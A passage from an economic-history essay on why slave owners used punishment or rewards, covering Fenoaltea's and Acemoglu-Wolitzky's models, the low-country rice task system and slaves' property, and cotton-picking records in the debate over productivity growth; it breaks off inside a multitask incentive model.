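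People who held slaves or convicts for only a short time lost less when harsh treatment damaged the workers' health. According to Fenoaltea, many observers noticed how badly temporary holders treated people in effort-intensive work, and legislators worried about this when they planned to delay emancipation. Owners who knew that freedom was coming on a fixed date had less reason to preserve a slave's health beyond it. Convicts who rowed in galleys for a fixed term were lucky to survive it. These are cases of low \(d\) in the model, and punishment was severe, as the model predicts.

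### Whom owners freed

If manumission was a reward, the two accounts predict that owners offered it most in work that needed care or was hard to monitor. Freedom was also the largest reward an owner could give, and the model requires a larger reward as the sign of effort becomes less reliable.

The broad pattern holds across many societies. Orlando Patterson's comparative history of slavery, which Fenoaltea cites, links high rates of manumission with city life in ancient Greece and Rome, Han dynasty China, most Islamic societies, South Africa, the Caribbean and Latin America. Slaves in cities worked in crafts, trades and services, while gang labour was found in the countryside. In the United States, where most slaves worked on plantations, owners freed about six in every ten thousand slaves a year in the 1850s.

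Plantation owners who let field hands buy their freedom were very rare. The economist John Moes, who thought self-purchase could be profitable for slave owners in general, had cited two such planters. Fenoaltea traced the sources and concluded that both were almost certainly the same man, John McDonogh of Louisiana. McDonogh's business was in fact a brickyard combined with building and property, and his slaves were skilled mechanics who built fine houses.

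Rome seems to have freed slaves far more often than the United States. One historian estimated from the revenue of a tax on manumissions that owners freed 16,000 slaves a year between 81 and 49 BC. In a slave population of three to four million, that is four or five in a thousand a year, or seven to nine times the American rate. Another historian, P. A. Brunt, dismissed such calculations as worthless, and Fenoaltea thinks he was probably right.

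Other Roman evidence is less exact but harder to dismiss. Cicero mentioned six years as the normal length of captivity, and Romans regarded a ban on freeing a particular slave as an unusual punishment. An inscription at Ostia, the port of Rome, lists the town's former slaves with two names and its slaves with one, followed by a blank space for the name they would gain when freed. These were public slaves in a town, so the inscription shows little about farm workers. The emperor Diocletian's price edict valued an ordinary male slave aged 40 to 60 at 80 per cent of one aged 16 to 40. Buyers apparently did not value slaves mainly for strength or expect them to serve for decades, although high death rates would also have narrowed the price gap.

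Most of these figures describe whole societies. The evidence on occupations mainly concerns what freed slaves did. It is a poor guide to the proportion freed in each trade, because freed slaves came disproportionately from trades where owners used rewards. Even if most freed slaves in a town's records were craftsmen, most slaves there may not have been.

Household servants are a difficult case for the view that owners used rewards when they could not see the work. A servant who cooks and waits at table works in front of the owner for much of the day, yet owners often freed servants for loyal service. Owners presumably did not charge them for their freedom, since servants had little chance to earn money, but often required them to go on working afterward. Fenoaltea's account fits better, because owners wanted gentle and willing service in the household, and fear spoils it. Personal attachment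 may also explain why owners freed servants, since they lived with them and sometimes had children with them.

Business agents fit neither account well. A slave who ran a distant estate or traded for his master did careful work that the master could hardly monitor, so owners should have freed agents more often than almost any other slaves. Fenoaltea argues that agents were more likely to remain slaves than others whom owners managed by rewards. This is probably because Roman law generally barred one free person from representing another, so a master could lose a useful agent by freeing him. He could reward the agent in other ways, such as letting him build up a *peculium*, a fund that the slave managed but the master legally owned. Manumission rates therefore understate how much owners conceded to agents.

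### Workers with nowhere better to go

Factory owners in the industrial revolution beat children but seldom beat adults. Chwe (1990), in *Why Were Workers Whipped?*, explained this by the workers' alternatives. An adult who was beaten could look for another job, but a child usually could not. Chwe used a principal-agent model, in which one person pays or punishes another whose effort he wants. In this model, threatening pain can be rational, and the pain falls on people with bad alternatives.

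Fenoaltea explained the beating of factory children first by their task. They worked such long hours that their employers can hardly have expected sustained care from them. He also argued that their age made them less dangerous to offend and less able to refuse the job, which is close to Chwe's explanation. Some employers beat only the younger children, which favours Chwe if children of all ages did the same work but fits both explanations if the younger ones had simpler jobs.

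The two accounts conflict more clearly over slaves. The law left a field hand and a goldsmith on the same estate with equally bad alternatives, so differing alternatives cannot easily explain why the owner whipped the field hand and paid the goldsmith. In practice, though, a slave in a port or a large town had better alternatives, with more places to hide and more chance of finding paid work, and towns were also where owners used rewards.

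In Chwe's model the owner can't change the worker's alternatives. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, assume that the whole purpose of coercion is to make those alternatives worse. Their employer spends money on "guns", which also include guards, confiscated identity papers and courts that favor the employer. Guns reduce what a worker would get by rejecting the employer's terms from \(\bar u\) to \(\bar u - g\), where \(g\) is the amount of guns, but they don't hurt a worker who accepts.

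The worker chooses effort \(a\), which is also the probability that the work succeeds, at a cost to himself of \(c(a)\). The employer pays a wage \(w\) after success and inflicts a punishment \(p\) after failure. To get effort \(a\), the total difference between success and failure has to equal the cost to the worker of a little more effort, written \(c'(a)\). The terms also have to be no worse for him than leaving. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2009), in the working-paper version of *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, show that the employer will then set

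\[
w = (1-a)\,c'(a) + c(a) + \bar u - g, \qquad p = a\,c'(a) - c(a) - \bar u + g.
\]

For a given level of effort, one more unit of guns lets the employer cut the wage for success by one and increase the punishment for failure by one. He saves on the wage only when the work succeeds, because he pays nothing after failure. An extra unit of guns therefore saves him 0.5 on average if the worker succeeds half the time, and 0.9 if the worker succeeds nine times in ten. Acemoglu and Wolitzky call coercion and effort complements because guns are worth more to an employer who wants high effort.

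When the product sells for more, the employer wants more effort and buys more guns. When the worker has better alternatives, each success costs more in wages, so the employer settles for less effort and coerces less. Acemoglu and Wolitzky conclude that coercion is always socially inefficient, because it is a costly way of transferring benefits from workers to employers. They contrast this with Chwe's model, where coercion typically increases efficiency.

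This model conflicts with Fenoaltea's account because it treats effort as a single quantity. It predicts that, other things being equal, an owner will coerce a goldsmith more than a field hand if the goldsmith's bracelet is worth more than the field hand's cotton. Fenoaltea would expect the goldsmith to be coerced less, because fear would ruin the bracelet. The model's contract also includes both a wage and a punishment, so an owner who pays well may still coerce heavily. Payments to slaves are therefore not by themselves evidence that an owner had stopped relying on fear.

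Acemoglu and Wolitzky accept that coercion is relatively rare in care-intensive work, but explain it differently. In their model, an owner coerces a slave more when the slave becomes more productive for him, and less when the slave has better alternatives elsewhere. A slave therefore has little reason to learn a skill that is useful only to his present owner, and would rather learn one that improves his chances elsewhere. So coercion works best in jobs that don't require the worker to learn skills specific to that employer. This explanation depends on slaves being able to foresee how a new skill would change their treatment, and to avoid learning it.

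The simple version of the model also assumes that punishing costs the employer nothing. That would make \(d\) zero in the example of mistaken punishment, and punishing would always be cheaper than rewarding. Acemoglu and Wolitzky consider costly punishment only as an extension, so their main results do not test whether owners limited punishment to protect their property.

### Telling the explanations apart

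An owner might reward a slave because effort was hard to see, because fear could spoil careful work, or because the slave knew something the owner didn't. These reasons are easy to confuse because the same job often involved all three. For example, an owner might be unable to tell how hard a blacksmith was working, and the blacksmith might need a steady hand and have his own method for hardening steel.

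When effort is hard to see, an owner knows what he wants from a slave but not whether he is getting it. If the slave has private knowledge, the owner doesn't even know what to ask for. An owner who watches a blacksmith all day still cannot threaten him for withholding a method the owner has never heard of, but he can offer the blacksmith a share of whatever better steel brings in.

Jobs that involve only one of these difficulties would let us tell the explanations apart. The table shows which method each explanation predicts on its own, assuming punishment is otherwise cheaper.

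| Kind of work | If the reason is hidden effort | If the reason is that fear harms care | If the reason is private knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delicate work that is easy to inspect, in a trade the owner knows | Punishment | Reward | Punishment |
| Heavy work that nobody can watch or count | Reward | Punishment | Punishment |
| Simple work in plain view, which the worker knows how to improve | Punishment | Punishment | Reward |

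The work at the Watertown machine shop was close to delicate work that is easy to inspect. Managers could find mistakes and punished men for them, but the foreman said the fear made things worse. This supports Fenoaltea, although it is one man's complaint about free workers. Household service also supports him, with the reservation about personal attachment.

The output of heavy work is usually easy to count. Digging leaves a trench and mining leaves a heap of ore, whereas the result of careful pruning may not appear until the next harvest. Effort therefore tends to be easy to measure in the same jobs where Fenoaltea expects pain to work. Most of his cases fit the hidden-effort explanation almost as well as they fit his own, and the vineyards fit all three explanations.

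A change in how owners measured work would be better evidence of why they paid rewards than another list of occupations. Suppose an owner finds a cheap way to check a craftsman's output, and the craft stays the same. If he had paid rewards because he couldn't observe effort, we would expect him to punish more and pay less. If he had paid them because fear spoils the work, or because the craftsman knew things he didn't, we would expect the rewards to continue. In the latter case, they should shrink once the owner has learned the trade.

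Cities had both more skilled work and more chances to escape, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Comparing porters with craftsmen in the same town would help, because porters did heavy, unskilled work but were about as close to hiding places. If owners treated porters as gently as craftsmen, the chance to escape mattered more than the type of work, as Chwe's and Acemoglu and Wolitzky's models would lead us to expect. If owners punished porters and rewarded craftsmen, the type of work mattered more.

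Estate accounts that recorded both whippings and payments, and followed the same people from one job to another, would let researchers control for differences in strength and temperament. The comparison could still mislead, because owners chose whom to move into skilled work and may have picked those who already worked well without the whip.

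## The task system: a fixed daily quota and free time afterwards

Planters in the low country, the rice coast of South Carolina and Georgia, usually assigned each field hand a fixed task instead of a set number of hours. The task might be a plot to hoe or a number of rails to split, and anyone who finished could leave. Most other English-speaking plantation societies used gangs, which a driver kept working all day. *Work and Culture* (Morgan 1982) traces the task system from the early eighteenth century to the years after the Civil War.

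### A day's task

By about 1750 the standard task was a quarter of an acre, a square roughly 105 feet on each side. In 1786 an absentee owner in Georgia sent his manager a chain of exactly that length so he could mark out the fields quickly. "Task" came to mean a measure of land as well as of work, and in the 1930s a former slave told a visitor that she owned three acres and a task.

| Work | Daily task |
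|---|---|
| Hoeing rice on inland swamp | A quarter of an acre |
| Sowing rice | Two acres |
| Threshing rice | 600 sheaves |
| Digging ditches | 600 to 700 square feet |
| Splitting fence rails | 100 rails, each about twelve feet long |
| Making rice barrels | Three barrels |

Olmsted found that planters divided field hands into four classes by age and strength. Children started as quarter-hands and rose to half-hands, three-quarter hands and, as healthy adults, full hands.

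The driver gave out the tasks and checked them. A former slave quoted in *The Ownership of Property by Slaves in the Mid-Nineteenth-Century Low Country* (Morgan, 1983) called him "the second Master". On one plantation that Olmsted visited, the driver could excuse people from finishing a task if the work was harder than expected, but he could not add to it. Drivers had no task of their own and so no free afternoon, and owners made up for this by having other slaves work the drivers' crops.

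A driver could easily see whether someone had hoed a plot, but not how well. Some planters therefore gave the same plot to the same person all season. As one of them explained in a farming journal in 1833, a slave who knew he would have to hoe the ground again had a reason to do it well the first time. Careless work would make more work for him later, so the driver was spared some checking.

Richard Cummings, a former field hand, said that a good, active man would finish at noon, one or two o'clock. Scipio King sometimes did two tasks in one day and took the next day off. Another man could finish by nine in the morning if he started before dawn and the ground was light. In 1773 a travelling preacher waited in vain for the ferry over the Santee River, then hired some slaves who had finished their tasks and got across at three in the afternoon. The former slaves were giving evidence for claims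 to lost property, so they had some reason to stress their free time. But Olmsted, who had no such reason, also reported that the more industrious hands often finished by two.

### Why everyone had the same quota

A slave who could do two tasks in a day usually owed only one. Barzel argued that owners did not fit each quota to the person's ability because slaves would then have hidden how much they could do. Economists call this the ratchet effect, in which workers hold back because good performance today raises what their employers demand tomorrow.

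Suppose the customary task is 20 rows and work starts at six in the morning (the numbers here are invented). A strong hand who hoes 4 rows an hour finishes at eleven, though he could hoe 40 rows in a ten-hour day. The weakest adult on the plantation can hoe only 16 in ten hours. Now suppose the owner sets each person's quota for tomorrow by what that person does today, and cannot tell a weak hand from a strong one pretending to be weak.

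| What happens | First day | Second day | Rows in two days | Free hours in two days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quota fitted to the person, strong hand works fast | 20 rows by 11 a.m. | 40 rows by 4 p.m. | 60 | 5 |
| Quota fitted to the person, strong hand passes for weak | 16 rows by 4 p.m. | 16 rows by 4 p.m. | 32 | 0 |
| Same customary quota for everyone | 20 rows by 11 a.m. | 20 rows by 11 a.m. | 40 | 10 |

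If the strong hand works fast on the first day, he gains five free hours once and then has to hoe 40 rows a day for the rest of the season. If he drags out 16 rows until four o'clock, he gets no time to himself that day but does less than half as much work from the second day on. He will probably pretend to be weaker than he is, and the owner, who hoped for 60 rows over the first two days, will get 32. With one quota for everyone, the owner gets 40 rows and doesn't need to know who is strong. The strong hand hoes 8 more rows than he would by pretending, but has ten hours for his own crops.

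This works only if the strong hand believes the quota will still be 20 tomorrow. Harry Porter, a former field hand, remembered that if people on his plantation finished even half an hour early, the master gave them more to do the next day. Slaves there had little reason to finish early.

One person's speed hardly affects a common quota for a hundred people, but if most of them have left the field by two o'clock, the owner can see that the quota is low and raise it for everyone. Slaves could have prevented this by all slowing down together. On many plantations they instead openly finished early for years, so they must have trusted that the quota would not change. Barzel's argument explains why everyone had the same quota, but not why slaves trusted that it would stay the same.

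Planters changed tasks when the work changed. In the late eighteenth century they moved much of the rice from inland swamps to tidal land, where they could flood the fields with river water and there was less heavy hoeing. Larger tasks of about half an acre then appeared. Because the increase reflected easier work and not how fast anyone had worked before, it gave nobody a reason to hide how fast he could work.

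### The strong, the weak and the evenly matched

Barzel predicts that owners would let able slaves finish early without giving them more work, and most former slaves from the low country remembered this happening. Weak slaves fare much worse in his account. The weakest hand in the example needs twelve and a half hours to hoe 20 rows, but if the owner excused him, others would claim to be weak too. Barzel concludes that even an owner who cared only about wealth would occasionally let a slave die of exhaustion, despite losing a valuable asset.

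To support this, he quotes the historian Kenneth Stampp, who wrote that masters on large plantations often drove slaves at a pace bound to injure their health. Stampp was describing large plantations in general, including those that used gangs, so his remark does not show that fixed tasks caused the harm.

In the low country, slaves often helped weaker ones finish their tasks. Richard Mack, interviewed in the 1930s, said that he finished his own task and then helped others with theirs to save them from a whipping. Planters saw husbands finish their wives' tasks, and one wrote that nobody ever objected. This made a uniform quota less dangerous for the weak. It also suited the owner, who got the work done without having to find out who was weak.

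A single quota yields the owner less when his slaves differ in ability. Suppose one hand can hoe 40 rows and another 16. If the owner sets the quota at 16 so that both can meet it, he gets 32 rows. Two hands who can each hoe 28 rows have the same combined ability, but with a quota of 28 he gets 56 rows from them, so he should be willing to pay more for the matched pair. Barzel reasons that if the owner still uses a single quota for the unequal pair, finding out what each hand can do and enforcing it must cost him more than the 24 lost rows are worth.

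Barzel calls his evidence for this prediction scanty. Olmsted described the workers on large Mississippi plantations as mostly tall, sinewy young men. Elsewhere he saw twenty ploughmen, none of whom looked full-grown, with a common task of an acre and a quarter a day. But any planter would have wanted strong young workers, whatever quotas he set. The four classes of field hand are better evidence, because they let an owner set one quota for people of similar strength. They also show that owners adjusted quotas to ability when it was easy to judge, as it was from a child's age. Ability was harder to judge among grown men, because a strong man could pass for an average one.

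Barzel also cites Olmsted's account of women who burned only a quarter of their usual ground when they worked by the day after heavy rain. Morgan cites the same scene without mentioning the rain, and suggests that such slow, sullen work is why planters rarely used day labour. He also cites a former slave's recollection that people without a task worked until five o'clock. This shows that slaves lost free time when they worked by the day, but doesn't show how much work their owners lost.

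### What task workers came to own

Slaves used their free time to grow corn, rice and potatoes, raise hogs and poultry, fish, and make baskets and canoes. The best record of their property is in claims for compensation. In December 1864, Union cavalry took food and animals from plantations in Liberty County, Georgia, including some that belonged to slaves. In 1871 Congress created the Southern Claims Commission to pay southerners who had stayed loyal to the Union for supplies that its army had taken. According to *Slavery, Freedom, and Social Claims to Property among African Americans* (Penningroth 1997), the commission's founders did not expect many claims from former slaves, because most northerners thought it obvious that property could not own property.

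In Liberty County, 89 of the 92 claims that the commission allowed came from former slaves. Morgan calculated that they claimed $357.43 on average, in 1864 dollars, with claims ranging from $49 to $2,290. The average award was $134.93. The commissioners made most of the reductions because they did not count goods such as buggies, poultry, beehives and clothing as army supplies. They rarely disputed that the claimant had owned the goods.

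Nearly all these claimants had lost hogs, and most had lost corn, rice and poultry. More than half had been field hands. John Bacon told the commission that he had sold a small crop, bought some chickens, and then paid $10 for a sow. He raised and sold hogs until he could buy a mare, and she bore the horse that the soldiers took.

The claimants were probably richer than most slaves. Fifty-three of the 89, or about 60 per cent, said they had lost horses, but most of the former slaves who gave an estimate thought only 15 to 20 per cent of the slaves on a plantation owned a horse. Morgan had not examined the claims that the commission rejected, and people who had lost little had less reason to file a claim.

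By law, all these goods belonged to the owners. In 1714 South Carolina banned slaves from planting corn, peas or rice for themselves, but many owners ignored the ban. In 1736 the Ball family paid twenty-two of its own slaves more than £50 for rice. By 1751 the legislature had relaxed the ban and only prohibited slaves from selling their rice and corn to anyone except their masters.

Joseph Bacon, a former slave, conceded that his master legally owned his property, but added that "a master who would take property from his slaves would have a hard time". Bacon had an economic right to the property but not a legal one. Some owners respected such rights even when they sold the slave. Charles Colcock Jones, a clergyman and planter, sold a field hand named Cassius together with his family, and then sent Cassius the $85 in his account, which included the price of his horse.

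No law protected slaves' possessions from their masters or from other slaves. Penningroth argues that slaves relied instead on relatives and neighbours who knew what belonged to whom, and that even masters respected the claims these people supported. The Wilson Center's *The Claims of Kinfolk*, a summary of a talk on his later book, adds that slaves also established ownership by displaying their possessions. When neighbours recognised a man's hogs as his, he was more likely to keep them, which is what Barzel and Allen mean by a stronger economic right.

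Slaves could acquire property without the task system. According to UNC Press's description of *The Claims of Kinfolk*, property ownership was widespread among slaves across the South before the Civil War, and most of the South used gangs. But low-country slaves credited the task system for what they owned. It gave them free daylight hours on weekdays, when gang workers would still have been in the field.

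Owners also kept issuing the same rations however much food slaves grew for themselves. July Roberts, a former slave, recalled that "every week we drew our rations no matter what we raised". If owners had cut the ration for each extra bushel, this second ratchet would have given slaves a reason to grow less or hide what they grew.

### Why rice planters used tasks

Historians still disagree about how the task system began, as Mark M. Smith notes. Morgan gives most weight to the crop. Rice is hardy and needs only a few fairly simple operations, and the drainage ditches already divided the fields into convenient plots, so planters could easily measure each person's work. In Jamaica, planters also used tasks for coffee and pimento (allspice), because they could weigh each person's basket of berries. They did not use tasks for drying coffee, which needed constant attention, or for harvesting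 sugar cane, which was too bulky to measure person by person.

Under this explanation, planters used tasks where they could easily measure output, which supports Barzel's account. It is harder to reconcile with Fenoaltea's. Tobacco needed care at every stage, so Fenoaltea would expect owners to reward careful work instead of supervising it more closely, but Morgan reports that small, closely watched gangs grew it.

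Ulrich Phillips, an early historian of slavery, thought that planters adopted tasks because they left every summer to escape malaria and needed a routine that would run without them. Lowcountry Africana's *Freedmen's Labor in Coastal South Carolina* quotes Elizabeth Allston Pringle, whose family owned a rice plantation, as writing that for a white person "to remain here a Summer would be Suicide". Morgan objects that many Caribbean sugar planters were also absentees, yet they used gangs. But this shows only that absence alone was not enough. An absent owner has more reason to want a fixed quota, but he can use one only if someone can measure the work easily, which was the case with rice but not with sugar.

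Planters may also have had to let slaves set their own pace because they depended on the slaves' knowledge of rice growing. Charleston County states in its online history of inland rice that captives from rice-growing parts of Africa knew how to build fields and control water. Morgan doubts this explanation. He calculates that only 15 per cent of the slaves who arrived in South Carolina before 1740, and whose region of origin is known, came from rice-growing areas. He adds that white planters in the low country left no record of valuing such knowledge. Their silence is weak evidence, though, because slave owners had little reason to credit their slaves with expertise.

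### Were these rights granted or won?

Sea island cotton, a fine variety grown on the coast, is a problem for the explanation based on the crop. It needed close attention, especially during hoeing and thinning, and one Georgia planter said in 1796 that there was "no possibility of tasking Negroes" in it. Most inland cotton planters in South Carolina used gangs. The coastal planters used tasks anyway, and by the early nineteenth century they had settled the size of the task for every stage of the work. Morgan suggests that they did not want to disturb an arrangement that was making them rich. Their workers were also used to tasks and would probably have resisted a change.

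Slaves fought over the size of their tasks. In 1767 a group quarrelled with their driver and complained to their master in Charleston that their tasks were harder than other people's. He sympathised, because he knew that some plots were much worse than others. A few years later, three men named Liverpool, Moosa and Dutay ran away after being punished for not finishing their threshing on time. Olmsted wrote that a planter who kept ignoring the customary tasks risked "a general stampede to the 'swamp'". James Henry Hammond, a South Carolina planter, tried to replace tasks with gangs and seems to have failed. Slaves also defended their property. In 1781 a group on one plantation tried to kill an overseer who wanted to take the corn they were apparently planning to sell.

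A pamphlet published in Charleston in 1822 gives another reason why tasks seldom grew. If an owner demanded more than was customary, his neighbours would reproach him and his slaves would become so discontented that they would be of little use to him. These consequences for the owner help explain why slaves trusted the quota enough to finish early, without having to rely on his promise.

But owners also had their own reasons to allow free time and property. Rufus King, a low-country planter, was sure that no slave with a well-stocked poultry house, a growing crop and a half-finished canoe would ever run away. Another master, after failing to catch seven runaways, reassured himself that they had too much property to go far. Slaves with property to lose were easier to hold, which would have lowered the owner's policing costs even if nobody had threatened to resist.

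After emancipation, freed people in the low country refused to work in gangs and often insisted on tasks. When an army officer urged two sawmill workers to keep northern hours, they replied that they wanted "to work just as we have always worked". From 1866 many freed people worked two days a week for a landowner in return for land they could farm for themselves the rest of the time. They evidently valued the division between the owner's time and their own, but this does not prove that they had been able to force it on their owners under slavery, when the law was against them.

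For some purposes, the model can be used without settling whether owners granted these rights or slaves won them, since an economic right depends only on what the slave could expect to keep. If raising the task by a tenth would make twenty people flee to the swamp for a month, an owner who cares only about wealth won't raise it, just as he tolerates shirking that would cost too much to stop. Resistance then counts as one more cost of policing. But almost any right can be explained this way after the fact, by supposing that slaves would have resisted losing it.

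The reason slaves had free afternoons matters when ability becomes easier to measure. If an owner allowed them only because he could not tell who was strong, an easy test of strength would give him a reason to end them. If slaves kept their afternoons by threatening to run away, he could learn from the same test how much more each of them could do, but he might still be unable to make them do it.

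## What happened to workers' rights where measuring became cheap

If owners and employers leave rights to workers because effort is expensive to measure, we would expect them to take some of those rights back when measuring becomes cheap. The task system complicates this prediction, because rice planters allowed slaves free afternoons even though they could easily measure the slaves' output. It was harder for planters to learn how much more a strong slave could have done. Cheap measurement should therefore threaten workers' rights mainly when it reveals what a person is capable of, or how he works unsupervised. Cotton planters learned a lot about each slave's ability by weighing what each one picked every day. Between 1987 and 1992, many American trucking companies put computers in their trucks and began to learn how their drivers drove.

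### Gangs and scales

Cotton planters used gangs for much of the planting and weeding. Slaves in a gang worked side by side at the driver's pace, so he could see anyone fall behind without counting or weighing anything. Robert Fogel compared the gang to an assembly line and claimed that slaves in gangs were on average over 70 per cent more productive than free farmers. He thought they worked harder but for fewer hours, and that planters allowed rest breaks and free Sundays to keep up this pace, not as favours. If he was right, owners would allow some free time even if they could measure effort perfectly, because rested workers earn them more.

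Olmstead and Rhode (2008), in *Biological Innovation and Productivity Growth in the Antebellum Cotton Economy*, doubt that gangs mattered so much. They read hundreds of cotton books and plantation journals and found almost nobody at the time who praised gangs for raising output. Planters also had reasons to use gangs that had little to do with spotting slow workers. Fogel and Engerman themselves pointed out that planters could divide planting and weeding into specialised steps. A planter's choice of gangs is therefore weak evidence about the cost of measuring effort.

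Cotton picking was individual work, so the overseer could weigh what each person brought in. Weighing was worthwhile because people differed widely in skill and because the speed of picking limited the size of the crop. A field hand could grow much more cotton than he could pick. For *Slave Productivity in Cotton Picking*, Olmstead and Rhode (2020) collected 755,005 daily weights for 7,022 slaves on 140 plantations between 1801 and 1862.

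Printers sold planters blank account books for this purpose. The most popular, by Thomas Affleck, first appeared in 1847 and soon came in three sizes, for up to 40, 80 or 120 hands. In one week of October 1860, the managers of Eustatia, a Mississippi plantation, filled two pages of an Affleck book with about 260 weights for 54 people. Rosenthal (2018), in *Accounting for Slavery*, uses such records to argue that planters practised an early form of scientific management, the systematic study of work that later became common in factories.

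Absent owners could also use the books to check on their overseers. In 1834 President Andrew Jackson wrote from Washington to his son in Tennessee about a disappointing crop. He had expected at least 180,000 pounds of cotton, weighed before the seeds were removed, and got no more than about 120,000. He told his son to keep a cotton book with each hand's daily picking and to hold the overseer responsible for its accuracy.

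### What planters did with the weights

J. W. Monett, a Mississippi doctor, described the evening weighing in the 1830s. The overseer read down his slate and called out anyone who had brought in less than their usual quantity. If he didn't accept their excuse, he gave them ten, twenty or fifty lashes. He judged people against their own past performance, which gave fast pickers a reason to hold back (the ratchet effect).

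Other planters used the weights in similar ways. In 1834 S. A. Townes of Alabama threatened to whip women who picked less than 100 pounds. Bennet Barrow of Louisiana several times had all his hands whipped because the total was too low. John Edwin Fripp of South Carolina whipped nearly all of his in October 1858 because they covered no more than the customary one task of ground a day, and he wanted them to cover more ground or bring in more cotton. In an interview with Marketplace (2018), Rosenthal described a case in which field workers might receive one lash for every pound they fell short.

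These punishments fit the earlier model, in which threats become cheaper than rewards as signs of effort become more reliable. A basket's weight was still an imperfect sign of effort. Charles Ball, a former slave, recalled that a day's work was 60 pounds in a good field, but only 30 or 40 where the cotton was poor. An overseer could allow for this by comparing people who had picked in the same field on the same day.

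Planters also used the scales for rewards. Rosenthal found prizes of extra food or clothing and contests between groups of slaves, though Olmstead and Rhode think contests were much rarer than historians suggest. The accounts of the Hillyer plantation near Augusta, Georgia, record many payments to slaves for cotton. A planter has to weigh cotton to pay for it, so cheap measurement may have made some payments possible.

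Olmstead and Rhode looked for written targets in thousands of plantation books and found only a handful. The Hillyer books list a picking task for each person in 1818. These tasks were large round numbers that stayed the same all season, and they were closer to people's average daily picking in 1817 than to their best days. All eleven people whose records allow a comparison averaged less than their task in 1818, and pickers reached their tasks on only 6 per cent of days. James Tait of Alabama lowered his targets in 1824 because long rains had damaged the cotton. During the 1826 season he lowered them for ten or eleven people and raised them for two or three.

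Some slaves on a Mississippi plantation ran away rather than face punishment for light picking or for "trashy" picking, which left bits of leaf and husk in the cotton. Trashy picking was faster and the trash added weight, so it was one way to reach a target without picking more cotton. Olmstead and Rhode suggest that pickers near the target may also have given their surplus to slower neighbours or left it in the field for the next morning. Daily weights cluster at 100, 200 and 300 pounds, as they would if people stopped at a target, but the overseers may have rounded the numbers.

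Planters did not take back all the time that they could now measure. They could have weighed cotton on Sundays as easily as on other days, but they seldom made slaves pick then. Only 1.6 per cent of the recorded weights come from Sundays, about a tenth of the average for each other day, and these are mostly from the rush of the harvest. Religious custom or Fogel's point about rest may explain this.

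These records show that when owners could easily measure each slave's output by weighing it, they punished people for falling below their own usual output. They sometimes paid slaves as well. The records can't show what slaves had before weighing began, because some planters were already weighing in 1801, when the data start.

### Whips or better seed

The average slave picked about 28 pounds of cotton a day in 1801 and 114 pounds in 1862. The historian Edward Baptist accepts these figures and attributes the increase to violence. In his 2014 book *The Half Has Never Been Told*, he argued that planters gave each slave a quota, whipped anyone who missed it, and raised it as soon as the slave met it. He wrote that enslavers "used measurement to calibrate torture", and so forced pickers to find faster ways of working (quoted in *What Historians Missed about the Baptist Kerfuffle*, 2014).

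This matters for the theory of concessions because an owner seemed unable to threaten a worker for withholding a method the owner had never heard of. If Baptist is right, the owner doesn't need to know the method. He can demand more cotton than the slave could pick without it, and leave the slave to work out the method.

Olmstead and Rhode give most of the credit to plant breeding. The seed common in 1800 produced cotton that was hard to pick. In 1806 Walter Burling, a Natchez planter, brought seed back from Mexico City, and over the next decades Mississippi planters crossed Mexican cotton with local kinds. The new plants had larger bolls, and the cotton hung out of them, so pickers could easily pull it free.

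The best evidence for this comes from cases where the same workers picked different varieties of cotton. In 1847, 58 slaves on the Stirling plantation in Louisiana picked a new variety called Mastodon on four of 86 days. After allowing for the date, they picked 32 per cent more on those days than on the others. Violence is an unlikely explanation, unless the overseers behaved very differently on those days. But four days is a small sample, and the Mastodon field may have been better land.

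At Oakland, another Louisiana plantation, slaves picking an old variety averaged 74 pounds a day in the Octobers of the 1810s. In October 1866, after emancipation, twenty freed people there averaged 157 pounds a day over two days, though nobody could legally whip them for a light basket. They may have kept skills they had learned under threat, however, and Olmstead and Rhode acknowledge that picking fell significantly on other plantations just after the war. They blame the disorder of the time, but we would also expect a fall if people had been picking harder out of fear.

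Picking rates for Sea Island cotton, by comparison, hardly changed over the same sixty years. Olmstead and Rhode reason that planters who had become better at driving slaves would have got more of this cotton picked too. Their argument is less convincing than it looks, because slaves on the coast worked by customary tasks and might have escaped the pressure Baptist describes even if he is right about the cotton states further west.

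Olmstead and Rhode also tested the rising quota directly, using actual daily weights to calculate what would have happened if each person's quota had risen after good days. In their mildest version, the quota started afresh each season and had only an even chance of rising when someone beat it by more than 20 pounds. Pickers would still have fallen short on about three days out of four. Olmstead and Rhode conclude that planters must have lowered quotas as well as raised them, or else whipped nearly everyone nearly all the time. But pickers fell short of the Hillyer tasks on 94% of days, so some planters did set targets that people usually missed. Those planters may have used the targets for planning or to calculate extra pay, or may have punished only the worst shortfalls.

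Baptist's evidence for rising quotas is mainly a few statements by former slaves, the clearest by Solomon Northup. The Chronicle of Higher Education reports that critics accused him of stretching his sources, and *Cotton, slavery, and the new history of capitalism* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2018) charged him and two other historians with mishandling evidence. *Correcting an Incorrect “Corrective”* (Baptist, 2015) maintained that intense coercion caused the increase. In the comments on a blog post, *Continuing the Debate on Slavery and Capitalism* (2015), someone who appears to be Baptist added that the existence of picking records supports his case for a new system. Planters did use the records to punish people, but Jackson's letter shows that they also wanted them for watching overseers.

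Better seed probably explains most of the increase, since picking rates rose so much within single plantations when the cotton variety changed. It is hard to say how much violence added, because the weights of cotton picked don't show how hard people worked. Violence may have mattered throughout without increasing much. A planter who had already forced people to pick as fast as the old plants allowed would have got most of his later gains from new plants, while whipping as much as before.

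### Measuring one attribute and losing another

Trashy picking is an example of a general problem. Suppose a slave can pick either cleanly or fast, and the overseer checks only the weight (the numbers are invented).

| How the slave picks | Pounds in a day | Value per pound | Value of the day's cotton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanly | 100 | 3 cents | $3.00 |
| Fast, with leaf and husk | 140 | 2 cents | $2.80 |

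If the overseer whips anyone who brings in less than 120 pounds, he gets 40 per cent more weight but loses 20 cents. The scales measure weight accurately, but weight is only one of the attributes the planter cares about.

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem in 1991. In a simple version of their model, a worker divides his effort between something the employer measures, \(x\), and something he doesn't, \(y\). The strain on the worker, \(c(x+y)\), depends only on the total. It is lowest at some total above zero, because most people would rather do a little work than none. On a fixed wage he supplies that much effort and doesn't mind how he divides it, so he may as well divide it as the employer asks.

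Now the employer adds a bonus of \(b\) for each unit of \(x\). What the worker gains from a little more effort is

\[
b - c'(x+y) \ \text{ on } x, \qquad -c'(x+y) \ \text{ on } y.
\]

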